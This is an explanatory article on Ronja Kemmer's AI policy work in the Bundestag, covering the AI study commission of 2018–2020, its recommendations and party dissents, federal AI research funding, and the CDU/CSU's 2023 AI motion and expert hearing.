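# Ronja Kemmer on AI policy: the Bundestag's AI commission, research funding and the EU AI Act

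## Kemmer's career and the creation of the AI commission, 2014–2018

Ronja Kemmer (born 1989) is a German politician of the Christian Democratic Union (CDU). She sat in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, from December 2014 to May 2026 and has since run digital policy in the state government of Baden-Württemberg. She belonged to the CDU/CSU group, the joint parliamentary group of the CDU and its Bavarian sister party, also called the Union. From 2018 to 2020 she led the group's members in the Bundestag's study commission on artificial intelligence, and she continued to work on AI in other parliamentary offices until she left the Bundestag. Much of the resulting work is in the name of a commission or the whole group, so it takes some care to distinguish Kemmer's own views from those of other members.

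### From economics to digital policy

Kemmer trained as an economist. She took a bachelor's degree at Tübingen and Lund, then a double master's at Hohenheim and Pavia. She finished the master's in November 2015, almost a year after entering parliament. Before that, she had worked for a member of the state parliament and chaired a state branch of the Christian Democratic students' association.

Ronja Kemmer entered the Bundestag in December 2014, replacing Andreas Schockenhoff, a CDU member who had died. In Germany, a vacant seat goes to the next candidate on the party's state list, without a by-election. She won the Ulm constituency at the 2017 election and held it until May 2026. Her own CV, from early 2026, lists her as the directly elected member for Ulm since December 2014, which is accurate only from 2017.

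Kemmer's AI work began in 2018, when she joined the committees for research and for digital affairs. That September she became the CDU/CSU group's *Obfrau*, or spokesperson, in the AI commission, a post she held until the commission finished in October 2020. From 2020 she was also the group's representative for AI. She was its spokesperson in the digital committee from December 2021 to February 2025, and in spring 2025 she became a deputy chair of the whole group, responsible for research, technology, space, digital affairs and the modernisation of the state. This was her most senior federal post, since a deputy chair oversees the group's legislative work in her field. She also took related seats, including one on the supervisory board of the federal agency for breakthrough innovation (from 2020) and one in the senate of the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, the applied research organisation (from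 January 2026).

After the 2026 state election in Baden-Württemberg, Kemmer co-chaired the working group on digitisation in the coalition talks between the Greens and the CDU. The new government then made her its chief information officer, under the interior minister, Manuel Hagel. The job is mainly about public administration. In August 2026 the Stuttgarter Nachrichten article *Digitale Verwaltung* described her task as digitising the state's offices. It reported that Kemmer wants dealings with the authorities to become as simple as online banking and is convinced that there will be progress in 2027.

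AI seems to be a smaller part of the state's digital portfolio, and to be treated there as a matter of skills. The state's digital website, where *LÄND of GovTech* (Hradezky, 2026) announced a conference on digital administration, has a page for Kemmer under the title "Chief Digital Officer". Its menu includes an entry on AI skills alongside broadband, mobile networks, cybersecurity and e-government. It has no heading for regulation, which took up so much of Kemmer's time in Berlin.

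### What a study commission can do

An *Enquete-Kommission*, or study commission, is a temporary body that the Bundestag sets up to study a large subject and recommend action. It cannot pass laws, and its advice does not bind the government or the Bundestag. The main difference from an ordinary committee is that outside experts sit as members instead of only being invited to hearings. Nadine Schön, who opened for the CDU/CSU in the Bundestag's debate on the AI commission on 28 June 2018, said she looked forward to arguing with researchers, theologians, entrepreneurs, employers and unions (stenographic record, *Plenarprotokoll 19/42*, 2018).

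Members of the Bundestag both like and distrust study commissions, largely because they stand apart from everyday politics. Daniela Kolbe of the Social Democrats (SPD), who later chaired the AI commission, said in the debate that she was fond of them because they start from the science and look for agreement across party lines, both of which she often missed in current politics. Mario Mieruch, a member without a group, told the chamber that experts from the study commission on the internet and digital society, which had finished five years earlier, were still complaining that almost none of their proposals had led to a decision. Petra Sitte of Die Linke, the Left party, hoped that the new commission's results would not be filed away and forgotten.

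The worry persisted in 2020, while the AI commission was still at work. In a question to the government (Bundestag *Drucksache 19/18616*), members pressed it to put the commission's recommendations into practice without delay.

### From the coalition's plan to the Bundestag's vote

The governing coalition proposed the commission. On 7 and 8 May 2018, the executive boards of its parliamentary groups decided that the CDU/CSU and the SPD would table a motion in June and get it passed before the summer break. The CSU-Landesgruppe's text, *Einrichtung einer Enquete-Kommission im Bundestag* (2018), lists three core questions: how to deal with AI, whether it needs national, European or international rules so that the technology serves people, and how much decision-making power humans must keep. The EU AI Act later settled much of the second question.

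Eleven groups of questions follow. Some are ethical, such as whether there are areas of life where using AI is indefensible or ethically required. Others concern work and collective bargaining, data protection, the need for basic research, and the transfer of results to small and medium-sized firms. The boards wanted a balanced debate, but with the opportunities "in the foreground". They also asked how ethics might create more economic value. They wanted Germany to take the lead in AI innovation, which no study commission could achieve by itself.

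This coalition text names no individual member. It shows what the leaders of Kemmer's group had agreed with the SPD before she took up her post and cannot count as her own statement.

By the time the motion reached the floor, the proposed title had widened from AI's "economic potential" in May to its "economic, social and ecological potential" in June. Anna Christmann of the Greens credited talks across the groups for the breadth of the mandate, and her colleague Dieter Janecek thanked the other groups for taking up Green ideas. But the Greens did not sign the motion, which the CDU/CSU, the SPD, the liberal FDP and Die Linke tabled together. Marc Jongen of the right-wing AfD complained that nobody had asked his group to join. Tankred Schipanski (CDU/CSU) replied that the sponsors had asked every group. All the groups voted in favour.

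Kemmer did not speak, but four other CDU/CSU members did, and their speeches are the best guide to the group's position just before she became its spokesperson in the commission. Schön wanted Germany to develop AI itself, based on its own social and cultural values, and contrasted this with China, where she said the dignity of the individual counted for little. Schipanski looked to the commission for ethical limits and thought it should give people pause that even Elon Musk was calling for regulation. Hansjörg Durz asked for an urgent debate that was open to innovation and started from the opportunities. Andreas Steier, an engineer who had worked on driver assistance systems, called data the most important ingredient and argued that German developers could win customers with quality and high safety standards. The four wanted both rules and speed, but none explained which should take priority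 when the two conflict, which became the central question in most later arguments about AI law.

Other speakers were more definite. Mario Brandenburg of the FDP opposed regulating in advance and proposed "regulatory sandboxes", controlled and lightly regulated test environments where researchers could experiment before lawmakers stepped in. Kolbe of the SPD pointed to software that helps judges in Pennsylvania decide on early release and, she argued, gives heavy weight to skin colour. René Röspel doubted that the gains from AI would spread fairly without political help. Jessica Tatti of Die Linke wanted a legal framework so that the field would not fall to Facebook, Alibaba, Google and Amazon.

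Speakers from several sides also complained about the timing. Martin Hebner (AfD) interrupted Schön to ask what she still hoped to define by 2020, since companies were already using the technology. She answered that the job of politics is to set the framework, not to tell firms how to organise their work. Brandenburg listed countries from Canada to South Korea that already had national strategies. Christmann feared that the commission would become a fig leaf for delay, and noted that she had seen neither a concept nor a budget for the AI centre that Germany had promised to build with France. Schipanski assured her that the government's projects would continue in parallel. He added that the government would present its own AI strategy that autumn, and saw no harm in this because the strategy's results could feed into the commission's work. Even so, the government would fix its main lines about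 two years before the commission reported.

### The dispute over closed meetings

The only real dispute that day was over public access. The motion provided for the commission to meet in private, and the Greens tabled an amendment.

Christmann based her case on Schön's own call for a broad debate across society that included the population. She argued that if people are to be at the centre of AI policy, politicians have to inform and involve them, and a closed commission does neither. Newspapers were full of wild speculation, and many readers had no clear idea what to expect from the technology. In her view, people have to trust AI before they accept it and accept it before they use it, so even someone who cared only about getting AI into the economy had a reason to open the commission to the public. She could also point to support from business, since the German AI association had just published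 a nine-point plan that included public education and debate.

Janecek told the chamber that President Macron and Cédric Villani, the mathematician behind the French AI strategy, had held more than 200 local events in France. He said Finland was offering its population a basic course in AI, and admitted that he had signed up for it but not finished it.

Study commissions have usually worked with little public attention until their final report. The earlier commission on the internet and digital society had opened its work to the public to a degree that was new for the Bundestag, but the AI commission returned to the usual practice.

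The amendment failed. Die Linke, the Greens, the AfD and one member of the FDP voted for it, so the majority against must have been the two coalition groups and the rest of the FDP. Die Linke thus voted to change a motion it had co-sponsored. The coalition members who spoke after Christmann gave no reasons for opposing the amendment. Schipanski answered her by name, but he addressed only the fig leaf criticism, not the closed meetings. The majority's reason may have been the usual argument that politicians and experts concede more when nobody is watching, which is not a bad one for a body that is supposed to find consensus. Kemmer said nothing on the matter in that debate.

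### Seats, spokespeople and project groups

The commission first met on 27 September 2018, in the presence of the Bundestag's president, Wolfgang Schäuble, according to the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Bundestag setzt Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz ein* (2018). It had 19 members of parliament and 19 experts. After two years of debating, analysing and "sometimes also arguing", the commission delivered a report of more than 800 pages, according to the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* (2020).

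An *Obfrau* coordinates her parliamentary group's work in a committee or commission and speaks for the group there. Röspel was the SPD's spokesperson. Rise of AI's conference speaker biography, *Ronja Kemmer, MdB*, calls Kemmer "chairwoman for the Union parliamentary group" in the commission, which could be misread to mean that she chaired the commission itself, a position Kolbe held. In the Bundestag's programme for a public event of the commission, experts made up the panels on health, mobility and work, and Kemmer summed up for the CDU/CSU at the end.

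Much of the detailed work happened in six project groups. The Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020) has their line-up as of June 2020:

| Project group | Fields | Chair |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI and the economy | industry, finance, services, innovation | Ronja Kemmer (CDU/CSU) |
| 2. AI and the state | administration, security, infrastructure | Anke Domscheit-Berg (Die Linke) |
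| 3. AI and health | care, sport | Anna Christmann (Greens) |
| 4. AI and work, education, research | – | René Röspel (SPD) |
| 5. AI and mobility | energy, logistics, environment | Daniela Kluckert (FDP) |
| 6. AI and media | social media, opinion formation, democracy | Joana Cotar (AfD) |

Each parliamentary group held one chair, and the CDU/CSU's was in the field closest to Kemmer's degree. She was also an ordinary member of project group 6, on media.

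Each expert was listed under a parliamentary group, so the experts were not a neutral block between the parties. The CDU/CSU's five full members in Kemmer's project group were three politicians and two experts, Wolfgang Ecker and Tina Klüwer. With the SPD's three members, the coalition had eight of the thirteen seats, but the CDU/CSU could not write the chapter on the economy alone, even though Kemmer chaired the group.

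The Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (December 2019) outlines the work of the project group Kemmer chaired. The members had discussed ecosystems for start-ups, "moonshot" projects, shared data spaces where companies could find good data for developing AI, and sandboxes for trying out ideas quickly, much as Brandenburg had proposed in the June debate. A minority objected that only AI that serves the common good deserves public support. Kemmer was responsible as chair for how the group worked, but the summary is the group's text and its proposals were not necessarily hers.

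## The AI commission's findings and the CDU/CSU position, 2019–2020

The economy group that Kemmer chaired met from February to September 2019. In its December summary for the Bundestag, the group described how its members were at first split into two camps. One connected AI with productivity, sustainability and a better life, while the other pointed to the harm that digitisation was already doing to social justice and the labour market, and feared that AI would make it worse. Both could cite studies, but nobody had generally accepted data for a reliable forecast of measures such as productivity growth. So the members agreed on where they wanted the economy to be in 2030, and worked out what start-ups, medium-sized firms and large companies could do to get there.

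The majority welcomed binding standards for law, ethics and data, as long as firms could still grow quickly inside and outside Europe. They warned that a pioneer in ethics has little chance of success without technical skills, good infrastructure and business models that can grow. To win over a doubtful public, they suggested an information campaign and an international label for AI products, similar to the energy rating on electrical appliances. They said a regulatory sandbox could be a particular hospital or a motorway. Dissenting opinions (*Sondervoten*), in which members disagree with the majority text or add to it, could appear only in the final report.

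The Bundestag debated the commission's interim report on 20 December 2019, ten months before the commission finished its work. Achim Berg, president of the digital industry association Bitkom, said politicians should start acting "tomorrow" and not wait until they had written down every clever thought (Bitkom, 2019). He suggested starting with health care, since the experts had already proposed giving researchers better access to data.

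### The public presentation of September 2020

The groups on work, mobility and media published their summaries on 25 September 2020, according to the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Arbeit mit KI und trotz KI* (2020). The commission presented its results in public three days later, and Kemmer summed up for the CDU/CSU. The programme, the Bundestag's *Mit Künstlicher Intelligenz jetzt Zukunft gemeinsam gestalten!* (2020), allotted 15 minutes in total to her, Mario Brandenburg of the FDP and Petra Sitte of Die Linke. Her remarks do not appear in the programme or in the account her party colleague Andreas Steier published the same day, so the Union's position is taken here from Steier, who wanted opportunities and safety to carry equal weight and AI to serve people.

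Steier also cited a Bitkom survey in which 68 per cent of respondents saw AI mainly as an opportunity, up from 48 per cent three years earlier, and suggested that the commission had contributed to the increase. The survey cannot show whether it did, and the commission is not the most likely cause, since it met mostly behind closed doors.

His list of the economy group's recommendations follows the December 2019 summary almost word for word, and even includes a stray footnote number after the cloud project GAIA-X. He left out the group's remark that it could not yet judge that project.

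### What the final report recommends

On 28 October 2020 the commission's members handed their final report (*Drucksache 19/23700*) to the Bundestag's president, Wolfgang Schäuble. A Bundestag (2020) photograph shows Kemmer among them. Two members, the trade unionist Lothar Schröder and the SPD's spokesperson René Röspel, soon published a selection of verbatim extracts for union readers. Their selection favours passages about work. Schröder and Röspel (2020) counted 94 meetings, 71 dissenting opinions and six replies to those opinions.

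The commission defined AI systems as "intelligent systems" that people design, out of hardware, software or both, to solve complex problems by analysing data and responding in a suitable way. This is nearly circular, because the definition relies mainly on the word "intelligent". In practice the members used the term more narrowly, for learning systems, in which the initial configuration is only a starting point and training on data shapes how the system does its task. They also confined themselves to systems already in use or realistic within a few years. They wrote that no existing system came anywhere near human abilities, and that one was very unlikely to do so in the short or medium term. That forecast now looks poor. It may also explain why the members debated particular uses of AI, such as reading a scan, and paid little attention to models that can serve almost any use.

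The commission believed AI needed both general and sector-specific rules. Existing law already applied, including rules on data protection, copyright, equal treatment and road traffic. The commission also wanted Germany to press for a single European strategy that built on the European Commission's 2020 White Paper, with certification, approval procedures and voluntary commitments as possible tools. To avoid putting AI under general suspicion, the members recommended limiting new requirements to high-risk applications. How transparent a system had to be would depend on how critical it was in each case.

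Products with learning components already fell under the rules on product safety and product liability. According to Steier's list, the mobility group advised lawmakers to check which existing rules they could use, even for self-driving cars, before changing any.

The members agreed less on supervision. The SPD wanted an "Algorithmen-TÜV", named after the bodies that inspect German cars, to check software for discrimination in areas such as credit and job applications. The commission could not agree on it, as Hoffmann (2020) reported in *Nicht besonders clever*. The media group, to which Kemmer belonged, did recommend an independent body to help check the origin and authenticity of media content.

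The commission set its strictest limits on the state's use of AI, largely because the constitution left it little choice. Under German law, an authority may fully automate a decision only if a statute allows this and fixes the outcome once certain conditions are met. Where an authority has discretion, citizens can challenge its decision in court, and a judge must know the reasons to review it. Neural networks do not produce such reasons, so the commission ruled them out for discretionary decisions as long as they remain black boxes.

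AI that only advises an official is a harder case, and no statute covered it. The commission argued that if officials nearly always follow the AI's recommendation, the recommendation itself burdens the citizen, and the authority needs a legal basis for using it. The case for a new law is weaker if officials often depart from the recommendation. This is a good argument, and one of the few in the recommendations that a study could settle.

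In its summary, the Bundestag's group on work, the *Projektgruppe „KI und Arbeit, Bildung, Forschung“* (2020), argued that AI changes too fast and has too many uses for parliament to do much more than set the framework and help others write the detailed rules. Only 6 per cent of German firms used AI in 2020. The SPD-Bundestagsfraktion nevertheless counted several successes, including a recommendation to extend co-determination (employees' legal right to a say in how their firm is run) and more research into the effects of AI on jobs.

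Schröder marked 21 union demands with traffic-light colours according to how far he thought the commission had met them. Fifteen were green, four were yellow, and two were red: state support for part-time training and protection for whistleblowers. At least one green rating looks generous. Schröder counted a ban on autonomous weapons as met, but Sitte complained in the plenary debate that the commission had used only the vaguer diplomatic term *Ächtung* (proscription). Die Linke wanted the government to demand an immediate ban.

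### How a recommendation on data protection changed

The commission's advice on data protection changed considerably between the project group's text and the final report. In December 2019 the majority of Kemmer's group listed obstacles to collecting and processing personal data among the reasons Germany and Europe were struggling to compete. The SPD and the Greens rejected this in a footnote. The group wanted to wait for the European Commission's review of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, and for comments from business and consumer associations. Politicians should then decide whether reforms were necessary to help firms comply. The group had two modest measures in mind: uniform criteria for the supervisory authorities and model documents for each industry.

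The group left the wider legal questions to the full commission, which was less open to reform. The commission ultimately recommended keeping the GDPR's balance between data protection and innovation. Codes of conduct and certification should help clarify how the rules applied to AI where this was uncertain. The commission also wanted lawmakers to consider making it a crime to deliberately identify people from anonymised data.

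The practical help for firms remained in another form, but an endorsement of the existing law replaced the open question about reform. The endorsement was closer to the footnote by the SPD and the Greens than to the majority text of the group Kemmer had chaired. The Union stated its own view in a dissenting opinion.

### The Union's dissent

The Bundestag debated the final report on 5 November 2020. Kemmer was on leave and did not speak. According to the Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht, 189. Sitzung* (2020), Nadine Schön thanked her for her work and then explained where the CDU/CSU differed from the majority.

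One difference was that Schön wanted to move from *Datensparsamkeit* (using as little data as possible) to *Datensorgfalt* (handling data with care). *Datensparsamkeit* is a principle of the GDPR, under which an organisation may collect only the personal data it needs for its purpose. Schön argued that AI needs a large stock of data to learn from, that shared pools and trustees could provide it, and that Germany could build it while protecting people's rights.

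Elvan Korkmaz-Emre of the SPD was astonished that some dissenting opinions wanted to remove data minimisation or purpose limitation from the GDPR. She said the regulation protects people, not data. She did not name the Union, but Schön had just called for a move away from one of these principles. Schön had a point about what learning systems need, but she did not explain what would replace the limit on collection, and "care" is hard to enforce unless a law defines it.

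The Union and the SPD also differed on risk. Schön said the Union wanted regulation to focus on the concrete context in which an AI system is used, without sorting systems into very fine risk classes. Korkmaz-Emre presented a dissent in which the SPD argued that lawmakers should first assess the danger a use poses to individuals and society and then set requirements in several steps, because an Instagram filter and an autonomous weapon call for different treatment. The SPD also wanted lawmakers to avoid hasty rules and approach the right level gradually, which would require knowing who was using algorithmic systems.

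These positions are closer than they sound. Both parties, like the joint recommendation, started from how a system is used. A regulator who looks at context still has to decide which contexts are dangerous enough to justify special duties, and a decision that covers more than one case amounts to a risk class. The parties seem to have disagreed mainly about medium-risk uses. The joint text confined new requirements to high-risk applications, whereas the SPD's steps could also cover less risky ones. Schön did not say how the Union would treat medium-risk uses.

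Schön also did not say who had signed the Union's dissent. She called it "our" dissenting opinion and spoke for the group throughout. As the group's spokesperson in the commission, Kemmer probably contributed to it, and nothing in the debate suggests that she disagreed. Still, the arguments are Schön's and the group's. Stefan Sauer, the commission's deputy chair, came closest to linking Kemmer with a position on regulation. He warned that too many rules would weaken competitiveness and innovation, and was therefore glad that the group had Kemmer as its AI representative to push the subject forward.

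The Union did want some new rules. Hansjörg Durz, who had sat in Kemmer's project group, called for labels on machine-written news articles and for measures against deepfakes, which are convincing fake recordings. He wanted researchers to have access to data from social networks, because politicians can hardly write good rules for online debate without understanding how it works. He also praised a competition bill aimed at the power of large technology companies. These demands mostly concerned media and the big platforms, while Schön and Sauer's warnings concerned rules for AI in general.

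### Where the other groups stood

The FDP resisted regulation more than the Union did. Brandenburg told the Bundestag that his group had used dissenting opinions sparingly but had objected to regulating AI in advance. He argued that few Germans had enough experience of AI to judge it for themselves and that Germany was behind in many areas. He compared calling for strict rules in that position to coming last in a race and demanding a speed limit for everybody else. His colleague Daniela Kluckert wanted every ministry to choose and use ten AI applications.

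For the SPD, Röspel invoked the precautionary principle, under which the state should act against a serious risk before the harm is certain. Sitte agreed that higher risks should require stricter rules, and regretted that the commission had not done more work on risk classes, for which models already existed. She also wanted society to have access to algorithms so that it could control them.

The Greens had filed a dissent about social media. Anna Christmann called for clear rules on how AI selects the information, or disinformation, people see. She also welcomed the report's separate chapters on climate protection and the pandemic, which her group had pushed for. Danyal Bayaz, who had been in the economy group with Kemmer, said Europe could become a champion of AI ethics only if it also became a champion in using AI. Kemmer's group had written much the same a year earlier.

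The AfD's main concern was dependence on foreign technology. Peter Felser argued that human-centred European AI would need European hardware, software and networks, and warned that platforms could use AI to suppress unwelcome opinions. Marc Jongen also warned about state surveillance and regretted that the commission had rejected the AfD's proposal for a central AI campus, a German counterpart to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

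Despite all this, every group in the commission approved the report except Die Linke, which abstained. Sauer said that the commission had "lost" both Die Linke and the AfD, which is misleading, since Felser told the chamber that the AfD had voted in favour. Sauer's complaint about the more than 90 pages of dissent, much of which he blamed on these two groups, was better founded. Durz and Marc Biadacz, also of the CDU/CSU, criticised the abstention as well. The Bundestag took note of the report without a vote because no group had tabled a motion.

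### Praise and criticism

The warmest praise came from industry. Berg called the report a "mammoth work" that would be a lasting reference, according to Bitkom (2020). But Bitkom was not neutral, since Susanne Dehmel represented it in the commission, and the Bundestag's list of project group members places her under the CDU/CSU.

Hoffmann, writing in the weekly Jungle World, was much less impressed. She wrote that none of the project groups had developed concrete measures. The media group, for example, suggested that a digital tax might be necessary but did not say what it should look like. Hoffmann also quoted Sitte's reasons for abstaining. Sitte found no European idea of AI based on social and democratic values, and thought the commission had defined Europe's path only as competition with the United States and China.

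Hoffmann's verdict is too sweeping. The education proposals included making computer science a compulsory school subject, and the health group wanted patients to be able to release their data for research voluntarily and in stages, and to withdraw consent later. Daniela Kolbe, the commission's chair, had already insisted in the debate that many of the recommendations were very specific. But the criticism is fair on regulation. Much of that part consists of requests for others to examine, clarify or develop something, and it would be little help to a lawmaker who wanted to know which uses count as high-risk.

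Durz answered the charge of vagueness differently, pointing to recommendations the coalition was already carrying out. It was working on the competition bill and on a clause to give researchers access to social network data. The AI commission can take only part of the credit for the competition bill, because a separate expert commission on competition law had recommended extensive changes in September 2019.

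The job forecasts were weak from the start, as Kemmer's group had acknowledged. Röspel admitted in the debate that the members knew relatively little about how many jobs would change, disappear or emerge, and the work group recommended regular monitoring of each industry. Jongen said the loss of millions of jobs was inevitable, while Biadacz promised a great many new ones, including for people without a degree, but neither gave any evidence.

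The dispute about closed meetings also returned. Sitte accused the majority of delaying public involvement for at least a year and a half, until the results were there, and said this must never happen again in a study commission. Christmann also thought the online consultation had come far too late. Brandenburg, most of whose group had voted in 2018 against opening the meetings, now supported them. He regretted that the commission had written mainly for parliament and had not done more to involve the public. After two years of talking about high technology, he said, the members had produced 800 pages of paper, which he could not even read if he were an AI.

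## Kemmer on research funding and the federal AI strategy, 2018–2026

The government decided how much to spend on AI without waiting for the AI commission. In its AI strategy of November 2018, it promised €3 billion by 2025. The 2020 economic stimulus package added €2 billion, bringing the total to €5 billion in that year's update of the strategy. Kemmer's party, the CDU, was responsible for much of the programme because its member Anja Karliczek ran the research ministry at the time, but Kemmer herself held no government office.

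### What the strategy paid for

The money reached the ministries slowly. In answer to questions from the Greens, the federal government (Bundesregierung, 2019) listed about €92 million for AI in the ministries' 2019 budgets, two thirds of it at the research ministry. Another €50 million, with permission to commit €450 million for later years, was frozen until the ministries could agree on a joint plan. Critics were already objecting that €500 million a year was too little compared with American and Chinese spending. The government replied that the federal states and industry would add their own money. It also said that part of the €3 billion would count toward its general target of spending 3.5 per cent of economic output on research.

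The plans included 100 new AI professorships. The Alexander von Humboldt Foundation was also supposed to award up to 30 AI chairs by 2024, but by September 2023 it had filled only a little over half. Five AI research centres expanded, and the next government, a coalition of the SPD, the Greens and the FDP, made their funding permanent.

The AI commission's advice fitted this decentralised approach. It supported start-up ecosystems and shared data spaces, and rejected a central AI campus. In 2019, the government had turned down a central foundation for digital innovation for similar reasons, arguing that no single institution could steer so varied a field.

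It is hard to establish how much of the €5 billion the ministries spent. The parties argued about it in the plenary debate of 28 September 2023, recorded in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht, 125. Sitzung* (2023), and again in the research committee's report of June 2024, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2024). The CDU/CSU was in opposition by then.

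| Party | Claim about federal AI money |
|---|---|
| FDP | €160 million from the research ministry in the whole of the previous term, €1.6 billion in the current one |
| SPD, September 2023 | a rise over three years from €280 million to €427 million, and almost €500 million in the draft budget for 2024 |
| SPD, June 2024 | €85 million in 2020, over €400 million in 2023 |
| Greens | only half of the strategy's €5 billion used |
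| CDU/CSU | €3 billion set aside while it governed, then a cut of a quarter in the draft for 2024 |

The FDP's €160 million looks too low. The research ministry had budgeted €61.5 million for 2019, and the SPD's figure for 2020 would bring the total close to €150 million by the end of that year. The cut and the increase for 2024 could both be real, because the Union counted the two main AI items in the budget, while Holger Mann of the SPD counted more than 20. Thomas Jarzombek (CDU/CSU) complained that he could not make the government's written lists add up to €1.6 billion. Petra Sitte of Die Linke also suspected the ministry of counting things that had little to do with AI.

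Annual spending grew, but even the highest figure, for 2024, only came close to the €500 million a year that critics had called inadequate in 2018.

### Kemmer's argument in 2021

Kemmer set out her view of research policy in *Hello Ronja Kemmer!* (2021), an interview with SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation. She sat on the agency's supervisory board, and the questions were friendly.

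She argued that German research was still among the best in the world but that the country was too slow to turn ideas into products. She cited the MP3 player, which she said came from the Upper Palatinate in Bavaria but spread worldwide through an American company. In her view, Germany had largely missed the first phase of digitisation, including platforms and games, and must not also miss AI, blockchain and connected devices. She blamed a habit of regulating everything in advance "down to the very last detail", a lack of finance and too much bureaucracy for founders.

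Kemmer wanted researchers to get advice on founding a company much earlier, and science to be judged more by what its spin-offs achieve for society. She also wanted to examine whether helping research-based start-ups before they enter the market could count as a non-profit purpose. She called for better data on start-ups and a systematic comparison of how well institutions transfer their research. This last proposal is modest but useful, since without such data nobody can tell whether research transfer in Germany is slow everywhere or only in some fields.

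Kemmer also argued for a European approach, saying "We alone as Germany have no chance" against the United States or China. She said successful AI depends on computing power and hardware, so the EU should jointly expand its high-performance computing and build up expertise in semiconductors. She also wanted the EU to attract top scientists with research programmes that let them work in several member states.

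Kemmer was worried that 77 per cent of small and medium-sized firms had not yet invested in AI, but she gave no source for this figure. It is hard to compare with the 6 per cent of all German firms that used AI in 2020, because a firm can invest in AI before using it. In the 2023 debate, speakers put the share of firms using AI at 15 or 17 per cent. Federal Statistical Office figures for 2024 support her concern about smaller firms. The share was 20 per cent among all firms with at least ten employees, but 48 per cent among large firms and only 17 per cent among small ones.

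Still, slow adoption and slow commercialisation are different problems. A machine builder that subscribes to an American chatbot raises the adoption rate but does nothing for German research.

Her explanation for why founders leave also needs a qualification. At a Bundestag hearing on 15 May 2024, recorded in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 71. Sitzung* (2024), Nicole Büttner-Thiel of the German start-up association largely agreed with Kemmer about finance. She said young firms could find early funding in Germany but not later rounds, in which a single fund may have to invest €70 million to €150 million. Katharina Morik, an emerita professor of computer science in Dortmund, said her best postdocs had gone to America and founded companies there because German universities would not give them permanent contracts, not because of venture capital. If Morik is right, advice for founders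 would come too late for some of the people Kemmer wanted to keep, because they leave before they start a company.

### The Union's plan of 2023

In opposition, the CDU/CSU group turned similar concerns into a programme. On 4 July 2023 it adopted the position paper *Künstliche Intelligenz als Schlüsseltechnologie für Deutschlands Zukunft*, and in September it tabled much of the same text as motion 20/8414, *Künstliche Intelligenz als Schlüsseltechnologie für Deutschlands Zukunft stärken*. Both start from foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks by others. The group feared that Europe would come to depend on American models.

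The motion made nine demands:

- more computing capacity for large AI models, added to Germany's existing supercomputers
- separate access to it for start-ups, smaller firms and open-source developers
- a strategy for open-source AI
- the state as "anchor customer" for German AI start-ups
- support for university spin-offs
- a cluster of neuromorphic chips, whose design imitates the brain, for experiments
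- quantum computers linked to supercomputers, and research on quantum-assisted AI
- AI that federal offices and schools run on their own servers
- recruitment of researchers from abroad and lasting finance for the AI professorships

The group's tone became sharper between July and September. In its July position paper, it welcomed the government's decision to continue its predecessor's measures and complained only that the government had added nothing new. In its September motion, it accused the research minister of neglecting the AI strategy and attacked the planned cuts, including a cut in funding for AI computing infrastructure from €24 million to €18 million. The group also became more cautious about technology, and left out of the motion its July prediction that neuromorphic computing would be the decisive "gamechanger" in AI.

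Neither text names Kemmer. Friedrich Merz and Alexander Dobrindt signed the motion for the group, Jarzombek handled it in the research committee, and he, Nadine Schön and Katrin Staffler spoke for it in the plenary. Kemmer was not present at the hearing. She belonged to the digital committee, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung* (2023), but that committee only advised on the motion. In October 2023 she spoke for the group on European AI regulation, as the Deutscher Bundestag's *Debatte über die Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023) shows. The group seems to have divided the work, with Jarzombek leading on funding and Kemmer on the AI Act.

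Kemmer may well have helped with the plan, since she discussed both support for spin-offs and computing power in her 2021 interview. But it leaves out one of her main points, that Germany could achieve little alone. The motion mentions Europe in its reasoning but addresses its demands to German institutions, which the Greens criticised in committee.

### What the experts thought

Most of the hearing was about computing. The Union wanted to build on the Gauss Centre for Supercomputing, which joins the national centres in Jülich, Stuttgart and Garching, because constructing new buildings with their own power supply and cooling would take too long. Jülich already had a cluster of 3,744 graphics processors, the chips that developers use to train AI models.

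Boris Hollas, a computer scientist from Dresden, objected that a very large language model would occupy a research computer for weeks and stop doctoral students from working. This does not quite answer the motion, which was for extra hardware with separate access. His better objection was that firms need services made for them as well as computing time, and he doubted that a research institute could compete with commercial cloud providers. If the state did build a machine for AI, he wanted a European one in a country with cheaper electricity.

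Jörg Bienert, president of the German AI association, thought the Union was asking for too little. He described a government scheme to open existing supercomputers to business as slow, laborious and a drop in the ocean. He cited OpenGPT-X, a publicly funded project that had trained a language model with seven billion parameters and had lost a lot of time because the computer in Jülich was not available. His association had proposed a dedicated AI computing centre in a 260-page concept for the economy ministry. Bienert said the ministry liked the idea but had no money for it.

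The motion cited this proposal approvingly but did not demand it. Barbara Benkstein of the AfD had already asked in the plenary debate why it did not, and pointed out that the Union wanted the government to act only "within the available budget". This budget limit was the weakest part of the plan. Kristian Kersting, a professor in Darmstadt, compared the 700 graphics processors in his centre's computer with 10,000 at Meta, and better access rules cannot close that gap. Kersting, who told the committee that he had invested in the German AI company Aleph Alpha, wanted a national strategy for AI computing and much faster grant procedures.

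Wolfgang Nagel, a director of one of the five AI centres, disagreed and preferred several medium-sized computers to a single AI computer for €450 million. He expected that within five years people would stop talking about giant systems and would instead adapt open models on medium-sized machines. He was partly right. Kersting's team had already adapted an existing model into a prototype for schools, and many organisations now work this way, but demand for giant systems has kept growing.

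The experts paid less attention to the rest of the plan. As an "anchor customer", the state would order products before they were finished, as it had done with rockets and quantum technology in a €600 million programme of the German space agency. The position paper proposed that SPRIND design the scheme. Bienert could not yet see the state playing this role for AI models. He thought it never would without German models that authorities could run on their own computers, so this proposal depended on the one for computing power.

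Hollas rejected the demands on quantum and neuromorphic computing as premature, because nobody knew whether quantum computers would help AI at all. Jarzombek complained of "blatant misinformation" and said quantum computing already had a clear commercial market. Both can be right, since quantum computers may sell without being useful for AI.

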